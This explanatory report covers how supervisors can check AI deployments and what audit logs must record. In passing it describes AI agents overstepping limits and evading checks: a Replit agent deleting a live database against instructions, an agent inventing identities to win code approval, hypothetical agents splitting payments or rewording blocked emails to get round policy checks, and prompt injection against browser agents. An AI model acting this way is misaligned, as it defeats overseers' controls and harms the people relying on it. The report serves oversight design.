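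Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved. But one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs for an independent review. YouTube told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data.

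### Algorithmic trading

Long before most other supervisors, financial regulators had to deal with decisions made too fast to watch. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took nearly five months to publish an account. They concluded that the trigger was an automated program selling 75,000 futures contracts for one large investor, at a pace that took no account of price or time. Records of the orders existed but were scattered among many exchanges and brokers.

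In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report each order for listed shares and options by the following morning, including every change, transfer and cancellation. An investigator can therefore follow an order from the broker who received it to the trade that completed it. The database does not cover futures, such as those in the 2010 sale. Since February 2025 the SEC has also not required brokers to include the names and addresses of most individual customers, so an investigator who needs them has to ask the broker.

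Under the European rules, firms and exchanges keep the order records and must give them to regulators on request. The MiFID II directive requires firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including those they cancel. Technical standards adopted in 2016 required these firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that regulators could put orders from different firms in sequence. The standards also included a field in the order record for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

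Trading firms must monitor their algorithms as they run, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Surveillance software then searches the stored orders for patterns that suggest manipulation, and people investigate the small share that it flags. Firms therefore record nearly all of their algorithms' decisions, and software examines most of those records, but people review very few.

Order records show what an algorithm did, but not always why. American law forbids "spoofing", which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Honest traders also cancel many orders. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of using an algorithm for spoofing. The order data showed that he had cancelled nearly all of his large orders, but it would not have shown what the software had been instructed to do. The prosecution also called the programmer,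 who testified that he had designed the software to avoid having those orders filled, as the appeal court recounted in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

### Coding agents

Software companies already kept detailed records of code changes before they began using AI agents to write code. Version control software, most commonly Git, saves each accepted change with its date, its stated author and the previous version. When an agent rewrites part of a program, a reviewer can see exactly which lines it added and removed, and can usually restore the old ones. The company that owns the code holds this record and can require a person to approve each change before it enters the product. Every final change is then nominally reviewed, although reviewers may approve code faster than they can understand it.

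Git does not record how the agent arrived at the change. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow report. The agent reads 40 files, including one that contains customers' passwords, downloads a package from the internet to try, and writes and discards 11 versions. It then submits six changed lines, and the reviewer sees only those. If the agent also sent the passwords to another server, the evidence would be in the agent's log or the company's network records.

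Some of an agent's most harmful actions don't involve changing code. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised. Reviewing every line of code the agent submitted would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent carried it out by a direct command.

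Even the record of final changes can be misleading. Developers often combine several versions into one before submitting their work, which makes the history easier to read but removes the intermediate steps. The author's name is an ordinary text setting, so an agent's work may appear under the name of the employee whose computer it ran on. If an agent wins approval by inventing online identities, as one tried to do in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the version history shows only a reviewed and accepted change.

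### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis make decisions on thousands of streets with no supervisor present, but each car sends data to a single operator. The car's software can log what the sensors detected, how it classified each object, which path it planned and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. After a collision, an operator such as Waymo can replay the event in far more detail than a witness could supply. However, the cameras and laser sensors produce more data than an operator would normally want to keep in full, and operators do not publish how much ordinary driving they review.

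American regulators receive a much smaller record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order, which it amended in June 2025. The order covers crashes in which the automated system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Operators must report a serious crash within five days, such as one where somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, as Tesla did with its robotaxi crashes in 2025.

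The order does not require operators to report how far their cars drove, so crash counts can't show how safe a fleet is without mileage figures from elsewhere. Operators also don't have to report bad decisions that do no damage, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into Waymo after a video of such an incident in Atlanta became public. In November the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that cameras on its school buses had recorded the company's cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times that school year. Waymo recalled its software in December.

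A crash report can also omit facts that are in the operator's own records. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had video of the dragging but left it out of its first reports to NHTSA. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Brandes illustrates the general problem by inventing a record and changing a dissenting vote in it to agreement. The false version passed all four of his automatic checks, because only a comparison with another record could have exposed it.

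### Comparing the five deployments

The table below scores each deployment on the three properties that make review harder and on the share of decisions that supervisors can examine. M marks a measured figure or one derived from measured figures, and J marks a judgement based on the rules and cases above. The measured figures all concern content moderation and come from what platforms chose to report.

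| Deployment | Frequency | Dispersal | Discretion | Coverage | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and advice that a professional signs | Low (J) | Low (J) | High (J) | Nearly all final documents, fewer drafts (J) | 100% of final documents where signature is compulsory (J) |
| Content moderation, seen through the public database | Very high: 21 million a day (M) | Medium: 367 platforms (M), one database (J) | High for speech, lower for product listings (J) | About 79% of own-initiative restrictions on eight platforms (M), without the content | About 1% through users' appeals (M, rough) |
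| Algorithmic trading | Very high (J) | High, but with common record-keeping rules (J) | Medium (J) | Nearly all orders (J) | Most by software, very few by people (J) |
| Coding agents | Medium to high (J) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Nearly all final changes, a varying share of other actions (J) | Up to 100% of final changes (J) |
| Robotaxis | Very high (J) | High on the road, low in record-keeping (J) | Medium (J) | High for the operator, mostly crashes for the regulator (J) | High for serious crashes, very low for ordinary driving (J) |

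Supervisors may be able to see so much in these deployments because a single organisation holds the record and there is a clear standard to judge it by, more than because the volume of decisions is low. Trading and content moderation offer the best test of this, because both involve enormous numbers of decisions spread over hundreds of firms. A market regulator can reconstruct a sequence of orders to a fraction of a second and check it against defined patterns of manipulation, but a reader of the DSA database usually can't tell whether a platform was right to remove a particular post. Since volume is very high in both, the difference comes from what the record contains and how precisely the rule defines a violation.

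Low volume still matters for human review. A person reads every decision only where a professional signs documents or a company insists on approving each change to its code, and neither arrangement would work at 21 million decisions a day. A clear standard helps at that scale because software can apply it. Where the standard is vague, as with hate speech, a person has to look at each doubtful case, and at high volume most cases go unread.

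The explanation is weaker where it relies on there being a single record-holder. American share orders come from many firms, and investigators can follow them because the SEC made those firms report to one place in one format. Cruise alone held its robotaxi's video, which made it easier for the company to leave out the worst part of the crash. YouTube likewise holds the videos that Appeals Centre Europe wants to see. Having a single holder makes review easier for that holder and for anyone who can compel it to open its files. Everyone else also needs a record that the holder didn't make, such as the film from a school bus camera.

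These five deployments can't show how much weight each factor deserves. All of them have good records, either because a law requires them or because the operator needs them for its own work. A fair test would include deployments with neither reason to keep records.

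## Deployments in which supervisors see little or nothing

A supervisor who can't open any record of a deployment's decisions can't review any of them, however many reviewers they hire. This is normal for much of what AI systems do in private conversations, on personal devices and inside organisations that keep their work secret. Somebody can usually see the decisions, but often not the person responsible for checking them. The limits on supervisors' access generally also protect something worthwhile, such as a patient's privacy or a company's trade secrets.

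### Consumer chat

When someone asks a chatbot for advice, the provider normally has a record of the conversation but doesn't know what the person did next. In 2025 doctors in Washington state described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet and then used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at hospital with bromide poisoning and soon developed paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never obtained the conversation, so they couldn't check what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. OpenAI may have had the man's conversation but had no hospital record to compare it with.

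In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company then claimed 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI can count these conversations and read the chatbot's replies, but it seldom finds out whether a reply helped.

A provider could learn more by following its users' lives more closely, but few users would want that. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages partly because they expect nobody to read what they write. Software can summarise conversations without identifying the users to staff, but the summaries also leave out whatever happens after a conversation ends.

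### Contracts under which the provider keeps no data

Many businesses don't want an AI provider to store their data. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept business customers' API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but customers it approved could have "zero data retention" instead. Such terms were already spreading when *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) listed the privacy assurances that providers offered to businesses. Some customers could also turn off the provider's safety filters. Under its version of "no logging", Google kept logs for 72 hours for practical reasons.

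In May 2025 an American judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that consumers had erased. The order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no record of their conversations for a court to obtain.

These contracts help law firms and hospitals meet their duties to clients and patients, and they fit the principle in European data protection law that organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. The deployer can still supervise the system. A hospital, for example, can log every request and reply on its own computers, where a health regulator can inspect them. The provider can also check each request automatically as it arrives, without storing it. But it can't later search those requests for problems the checks missed, as Anthropic could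 when it searched its old test runs for break-ins.

### Personal devices and sealed servers

Some AI models run entirely on a phone or laptop, and the company that made them receives nothing. When a task is too large for the phone, Apple sends it to servers that discard the data after answering and are designed so that Apple's own staff can't read it. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check whether it protects privacy as Apple promises, but they can't see any of the answers that the model gave to users. In 2025, Meta announced a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp, whose messages it can't read either.

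In December 2024, Apple's software for summarising notifications showed some iPhone owners a false summary, under the BBC's name, saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was in custody, charged with murdering an insurance executive. The BBC complained, and in January Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. The error came to light because the BBC had published the original headline and had a reputation to defend. If the software had garbled a personal message, only the phone's owner could have noticed, and only by opening it.

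### Open-weight models run by others

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can run a copy without further contact with the developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military intelligence work. Meta replied that its terms forbade such use, but it had no logs that could have shown it the breach. The work became known because the researchers described it in a published paper.

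Open weights can make supervision easier for the organisation that runs the model. The organisation can record everything the model receives and produces, and keep the exact version for as long as it likes. An insurer with its own copy could rerun a three-year-old claim on the model that refused it. So a regulator with power over the insurer may see more of an open-weight deployment than of one that depends on an outside provider, while the model's developer sees nothing. People also have ordinary reasons to run their own copies, including cost, research and keeping personal data on their own machines.

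### Classified government networks

In 2024 Microsoft supplied American intelligence agencies with a version of GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet. Secrecy on such networks keeps adversaries from learning whom an agency is watching and how, but it also excludes most of the outsiders who could check the system's decisions. The American government's public inventory of how its agencies use AI leaves out national security systems. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

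Officials with security clearance, including each agency's inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress, can still inspect classified deployments. Even they may struggle to follow an AI agent from one agency to another. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government did not yet have a unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

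### Staff use of unapproved tools

In 2023 Samsung discovered that engineers had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. It then banned such tools on company devices, partly because it couldn't retrieve or delete what outside companies had stored. An employer may see from its network records that somebody opened a chatbot's website, but normally not what they asked. If the employee uses a personal phone, the employer doesn't see the visit either.

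Employees' use of their own chatbot accounts also makes the employer's figures for its official systems misleading. Suppose an insurer's agent makes 1,000 decisions and the log holds 950 of them, while claims handlers settle another 200 claims by copying answers from their own chatbots. The insurer reports that it logs 95 per cent of AI decisions. The true figure is 950 out of 1,200, or 79 per cent, and the files show the 200 chatbot decisions as human judgement. Employees have a real interest in privacy on their own phones, but it is weaker than a patient's, because they are doing the insurer's work on its customers' claims.

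### Agents that act across organisations

When an AI agent deals with several companies, each may be unaware that the others are involved. Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measures to give supervisors more "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

Agent identifiers are labels attached to what an agent does. An identifier could be a line of text sent with a request to another company's software, or a watermark on an image. Designers have to choose which actions carry the label, who can read it, and whether it points to one particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. An identifier for a particular agent could lead to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, and its user and developer. If people reported an agent for running financial scams, a regulator could match the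 identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. Identifiers would also help a reviewer piece together a motor claim from the records of an insurer, a pricing firm and a garage, if the three companies agreed to share them.

Real-time monitoring, in which software flags or blocks an agent's actions as they happen, works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because the software has to decide immediately. Some problems can be detected only by comparing several agents. If twenty garages' agents raise prices together, they may be colluding, but a monitor at one garage would detect only an ordinary price increase.

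Activity logs let investigators work out afterwards what happened. Chan and colleagues want them kept both by the deployer and by the companies whose tools the agent uses, since each sees a different part. They also point out that some harm appears late. If an agent hires staff for years, a bias in its choices may become visible only after the agent itself has gone out of use, so the logs would have to outlive it. Keeping records that long conflicts directly with the reasons for zero data retention. (What a log has to contain is a separate question.)

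All three measures are easiest when a provider runs the agent on its own servers, because it can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. People who run a downloaded agent on their own computers have no such intermediary, so Chan and colleagues consider which other companies could do part of the work. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments from the computing power they use and ask for proof that their operators log or monitor them. Banks and websites could refuse agents that carry no identifier. Neither approach would reach every agent, since a small one on a home computer uses too little computing power to be noticed, and some agents operate a website through its ordinary pages, as a person would.

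Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals carry dangers. If agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records of what the agents did would expose those people's private lives. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so asking them to watch deployments would mean monitoring much of society. And if banks accepted only agents from certified providers, customers would have to use those providers, even ones that logged too much or didn't support the customer's language. The researchers suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, giving supervisors summary statistics unless they can show a need for individual records, and offering free certification to people who run their own agents. They also call for more research before anyone puts the measures into effect.

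Those limits would address much of the privacy objection, but they would also leave most personal agents unobserved. That seems acceptable for agents that book restaurants. It is harder to accept for agents that move money, though users might themselves want those agents supervised. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that consumers are unlikely to trust agents with consequential tasks if nobody has visibility into them.

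### What developers have adopted

Developers had adopted little of this by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

| Subject | Finding among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Stable labels and network addresses that websites can check | 7 publish them |
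| Labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 use them |
| Signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when users reach a limit |
| Record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 give a detailed one, 6 a summary of the reasoning only |

The Index relies on public documents and correspondence, not tests of the agents. An agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose, and a provider may monitor more than it tells its customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The figures are therefore better evidence of what an outsider can find out than of what companies do internally.

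Even a developer that wants to supervise its agents may see only part of what they do. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents from templates. HubSpot can't anticipate everything customers will use the agents for, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Staufer and colleagues found that developers and customers face the same limits with other products of this kind.

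Signed requests are the most developed form of identifier. The agent's operator signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the method. The group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), also defines a standard place for operators to publish their keys. In the late summer of 2026 it replaced an individual proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), but it was still a draft that September.

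A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not that an AI model chose it, because an ordinary scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). A more basic weakness is that signing is voluntary. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes voluntary systems as ineffective because some browsing agents don't identify themselves at all. Companies also disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser did not. In a related dispute about which pages software may fetch, Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant works just like a human one.

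The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favors identifying AI agents. In October 2026 it published ten principles under which every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that the agent could not alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

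Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about what such a trail would reveal. A website may already record that somebody looked at flights, but an agent's instructions might also show that the traveller has a certain medical condition, has a limited budget, and is going to a job interview that her employer mustn't hear about. Flanagan argues that an agent can often prove that it has permission to do something without revealing who gave that permission. This would be enough for an airline, but an auditor judging whether the agent chose a good flight would also need to know what the traveller asked for.

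### Complaints and appeals

Supervisors who can't observe decisions can still hear from the people those decisions affect. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, used this point to explain why the US Congress seemed to do so little to check government agencies. They distinguished two methods. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a selection of an agency's work for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reason to prefer alarms, because on patrol it spends much of its time on decisions that have nothing wrong with them, whereas complainants report the violations that matter to them and do much of the work of finding them.

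An insurer can check an agent's decisions by reading a random sample of claims or by investigating customers' appeals. Appeals can reveal mistakes even in deployments that supervisors can't see into, because customers don't need access to the log to complain. But people complain only if they know that somebody made a decision about them, suspect that it was wrong, and think a complaint is worth the trouble. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. Every customer receives a refusal, and if 40 per cent suspect a mistake and half of those complain, the insurer hears from 200 people. Now suppose the agent quotes 1,000 people too high a premium. They see only the price, and if 2 per cent suspect a mistake and half of those complain, the insurer hears from ten. A job applicant whom software ranked 400th may not know about the ranking at all, and so would have no reason to complain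 about it.

People who don't know that an AI system produced an outcome can still dispute it, but they can't warn anyone about the system. They have no reason to ask for a rerun or look for others in the same position, and the organisation records their complaint as a dispute about one case. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. Nobody could have inferred that error rate from a single appeal.

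Complaints therefore depend partly on telling people that AI was involved. European data protection law gives people a right to know about fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and the AI Act will require deployers of many high-risk systems to inform people when AI helps make decisions about them. Elsewhere, the deployer often decides whether to tell people. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling agents to businesses generally leave it to those businesses to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

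### Incident reports

Organisations can also report their own failures, if they notice them and recognise that an AI system was the cause. The law usually requires them to report only the most serious ones. Since 2026, for example, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, but would not include a thousand wrongly refused insurance claims.

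Counts of incidents also depend on where people look. The AI Agent Index found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents. These were concentrated in browser agents and involved prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a web page as an instruction. Browser agents may be more vulnerable because they read pages written by strangers. Their problems may also be found more often, because any security researcher can download a browser agent and try to attack it, while very few can do that to an agent inside a bank.

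### Tests with prepared cases

A supervisor can send a system invented cases and compare its decisions with the correct ones. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks instead of using real users' logs. The method also works where no logs exist. A consumer group could ask a chatbot a hundred medical questions, or buy a phone and check its message summaries against the originals.

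Gender Shades, a 2018 study of facial analysis, shows how much outsiders can learn by testing a system themselves. It ran photographs of members of parliament through three companies' commercial systems, which guessed each person's gender. The systems misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but under 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The study needed no access to the companies' records or to any customer's photographs.

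Prepared cases show what a system tends to do, so they can't establish what it did to a particular person. As with reruns, the result holds only for the version and instructions that the supervisor tested, and a company may have given the same model very different instructions. Rare faults are easy to miss. If an agent gets one claim in 1,000 wrong at random, 200 invented claims have only an 18 per cent chance of exposing the fault. A tester who suspects a particular fault has a much better chance of finding it by writing cases that would trigger it.

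### Outside auditors

An outside auditor may obtain records that the public can't. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a company's audits of its own products, audits by a customer or somebody the customer hires, and audits by an ostensibly independent body. It argues that AI policy has relied too heavily on companies auditing themselves. These self-audits tend to reflect the concerns of regulators and customers, so a developer of police software thinks more about the police than about the people they stop. Hiring a consultant doesn't necessarily help if the company controls what the consultant publishes.

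Independence doesn't guarantee a good audit either. NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. It measured these differences after the Gender Shades study, and found that the systems could misidentify Asian and African American people 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues, who describe this failure, also surveyed audits in other industries, including nursing homes and children's toys. They found that public inspectors with limited staff tend to respond to complaints or signs of risk instead of inspecting everyone. Inspectors may therefore never examine an AI deployment if the people it affects don't know enough to complain.

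Which substitutes a supervisor can use depends on what hides the decisions. The entries below are judgements based on the cases above.

| Deployment | Who can see the decisions | Would affected people know to complain? | Could an outsider run prepared cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | User and provider | Users, if they connect the harm to the advice | Yes |
| Contract with no retention by the provider | Deployer, if it keeps a log | Only if the deployer tells them | Only if the deployer agrees or the service is public |
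| Personal devices and sealed servers | Device owner | Owners often, other people rarely | Yes, on the outsider's own device |
| Open-weight model run by others | Organisation that runs it | Only if that organisation tells them | Yes for the model, not for its private instructions |
| Classified network | Cleared staff and inspectors | Rarely | Only with clearance |
| Unapproved tools at work | Employee and the tool's provider | No, because the file shows a human decision | Yes for the tool, but nobody knows which cases went through it |

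Supervisors have the fewest options on classified networks, because nearly all oversight there depends on a small number of cleared inspectors. Unapproved tools look almost as bad in the table, but they are much easier to deal with because an employer needs no one's permission to offer staff an approved tool that keeps a log. Some staff will probably still use unapproved tools on their phones.

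## What a log must contain for a decision to be checked

A log can have thousands of lines and still lack the one entry a reviewer needs. Suppose the insurer also uses an AI agent to refund customers who cancel their policies early. A customer paid £600 for a year's cover from 1 March, sold her car at the end of August and asked for the unused half of her premium back. Under the insurer's current terms, she is due £300 less a £40 cancellation fee, but the agent pays her the full £300.

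### One refund, field by field

The insurer's rules require an employee to approve any refund above £250 before the agent pays it. The log of this refund has eight fields.

| Field | What the log contains | What an auditor can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message of 1 September | Did the agent do what the customer asked? |
| Model and version | The exact model, and the insurer's instructions to it | Would the same system do this again? |
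| Retrieved data | The customer's policy and version 6 of the cancellation terms | What did the agent know when it decided? |
| Reasoning trace | A note that six months remain, so half the premium is due | How did the agent explain the amount? |
| Tool call and its arguments | An instruction to pay £300 to the account ending 4471 | What exactly did the agent order? |
| Authority | An employee's approval, at 10:02, of £300 to that account | Was the agent allowed to pay? |
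| Result | The bank's confirmation of one payment at 10:04 | Did the money move, and only once? |
| Later correction | A note of 20 September that version 7 of the terms applied | Does the decision still stand? |

The retrieved data explain the mistake. Version 7 of the terms had introduced the cancellation fee, but the agent's search returned version 6, under which £300 was correct. Without this field, a reviewer might conclude that the model had overlooked the fee and ask the provider for a better one, while the old terms stayed in the insurer's files to mislead the agent again. The reasoning trace wouldn't have corrected that impression, because it never mentions a fee. (How far anyone can rely on reasoning traces is a separate question.)

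The arguments of a tool call are the details the agent passes to the tool, here the amount and the account. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query's details and the data that came back. The log would score well on the share of actions it covers, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up one customer or all of them.

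The log must also record failed attempts. If the payment system doesn't respond to a £300 refund and the agent tries again, the customer may receive £600, and only the bank's confirmations will show whether both payments went through. If the payment software blocks an unapproved £300 refund and the agent then sends two payments of £150, each below the limit, a log of successful payments would show only two routine refunds. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent sends a reworded version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that got round the policy.

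Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log never includes, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, even a million refund entries can't show whether an employee approved any of them if the log has no approval field. An empty approval field is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the refund or the software failed to store the approval. Explicitly marking the start and end of each approval step might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem.

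### Recording the options the agent rejected

The eight fields show what the agent did but not what else it could have done, such as paying £260 or passing the case to a claims handler. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes a "decision artifact", a record of the options a system considered, the rules it applied to each, and why it chose one. He compares these records with the logs of admission control, in which software receives one proposed action and admits or rejects it. He then asks which of six audit questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

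| Audit question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an option available that complied with the rules? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor work out the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

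The decision record contained answers to all six questions, and the admission log contained answers to two. Chernov took the rules and the correct verdicts from a public library for Kubernetes, software that runs programs on groups of computers, so he could not choose verdicts that suited him. But he wrote the six questions, built the prototype and tested only ten decisions, and he calls the evaluation small. The questions also almost guarantee this result, since an admission log can't list alternatives that nobody gave the software.

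The last question is a weaker test than it looks, because Chernov reproduced all ten choices from the scores and rule results in the record itself. This confirms that each choice follows from its record, but a false record could pass the same check. The prototype also fully stored only three of the seven things that Chernov thinks a decision record should contain. It stored three more in part and left one out.

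His software has to list its options anyway before choosing one. A language model deciding on a refund may never write such a list, and a list it gives when asked afterwards is only its own account. A record of the options would still be useful for the refund, because seeing that £260 was never among them would help a reviewer find the missing fee.

### Fixing the claim before opening the log

Engineers mostly keep logs to find out why software failed, whereas an auditor wants to know whether a particular statement is true. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that audit records should be evidence designed for auditors, regulators and incident investigators, and that labelling ordinary logs for compliance isn't enough. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) sets out what records need to become such evidence,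 extending the framework of Nian and colleagues from single actions to general claims about an agent.

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding whether the claim is true.

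"Our agent is safe" and "a person approves every large refund" are both too vague to check against records. An insurer could make the second claim auditable by stating that in September 2026 an employee approved the exact amount and account for every refund above £250 before the agent paid it, as version 3 of the refund rules requires. An auditor could then compare the approval system's log with the bank's payment records, and a single refund above £250 without a matching approval would disprove the claim. If the insurer hadn't defined "large" in advance, it could dismiss an unapproved refund of £280 by saying that "large" had always meant above £300.

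This method comes from accounting. Under the international standard for assurance engagements, auditors must ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they will be able to obtain the evidence before they accept the work. Zhao argues that auditing AI agents requires three further conditions, because an agent's own software often writes the only record of what it did.

First, the log must cover every decision being checked. To support a claim about every refund, an auditor needs evidence that none are missing from the log. This usually requires a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's. The auditor compares the two to find refunds the agent didn't log and logged refunds that the bank has no record of, which may never have been paid.

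The approval must also cover the action's arguments, such as the amount and the recipient. If an employee clicks "OK" in a chat window and the agent's own software logs the click, the log doesn't show that she approved £300 for this account. Zhao would require a separate approval system to record those details. A September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum fields for audit records, but Zhao points out that they include only the requested action, not arguments such as the recipient. One approval can cover a list of twenty refunds. Zhao prefers such batches because people who must approve every action separately may come to trust the system too readily. No approval record shows whether the employee understood what she approved. That question falls under the EU's separate rules on human oversight.

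Finally, the auditor must check that the log is complete as well as unaltered. Software can protect stored entries from alteration without showing that it stored everything.

### When "undecidable" is the right verdict

Under Zhao's rule, an auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show even one violation, and supported if they show that the log captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

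Zhao illustrates this with an imaginary firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. An authorisation server, a mail gateway and the agent's software each keep a log. The firm claims that every such email in March met the policy.

| Email | What the three logs show | Finding |
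|---|---|---|
| A | All three agree, and a person approved the email four seconds before delivery | Met the policy |
| B | Someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | Violated the policy |
| C | The agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| D | The gateway delivered it from an account that several users share, but the agent's signed log omits it | Undecidable |

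Only email B contradicts the firm's claim. Email C's missing approval doesn't establish a violation, because the surviving records would look the same whether nobody approved the email or somebody did and the firm lost the evidence. A rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict in both cases. "Complied" would be wrong if nobody approved the email, and "violated" would be wrong if somebody did, so "undecidable" is the only safe verdict. Zhao's general proof takes the same form.

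Proving a violation therefore takes much less evidence than proving compliance. One unapproved payment disproves the claim that all 1,000 refunds were approved, provided that the approval log is complete for that period, whereas supporting the claim requires evidence about every refund. If an auditor finds 940 approved, 10 unapproved and 50 that can't be decided because records were lost, the compliance rate is between 94 and 99 per cent. The insurer shouldn't report 99 per cent, since that would count all 50 undecided refunds as approved.

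An organisation could lose its logs on purpose to avoid a finding of violation. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate failure but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. A regulator could fine the insurer as heavily for the 50 gaps as for 50 violations. That would remove the incentive to lose records, though the regulator still wouldn't know whether anyone had approved those refunds.

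Zhao made up the email records as a teaching example and didn't test the method on real audits. The proof assumes that independent records are accurate, and that an organisation may leave actions out of its log but never adds false ones, though real software may do both.

### What a hash chain proves

Many proposals for trustworthy logs rely on a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so the last fingerprint depends on the whole log.

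As a simplified example, suppose the agent pays refunds of £300, £120 and £85. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of seven times the previous fingerprint plus the refund amount. The starting value is zero, so the first fingerprint is 300. The second is 7 × 300 + 120 = 2,220, which becomes 220. The third is 7 × 220 + 85 = 1,625, which becomes 625.

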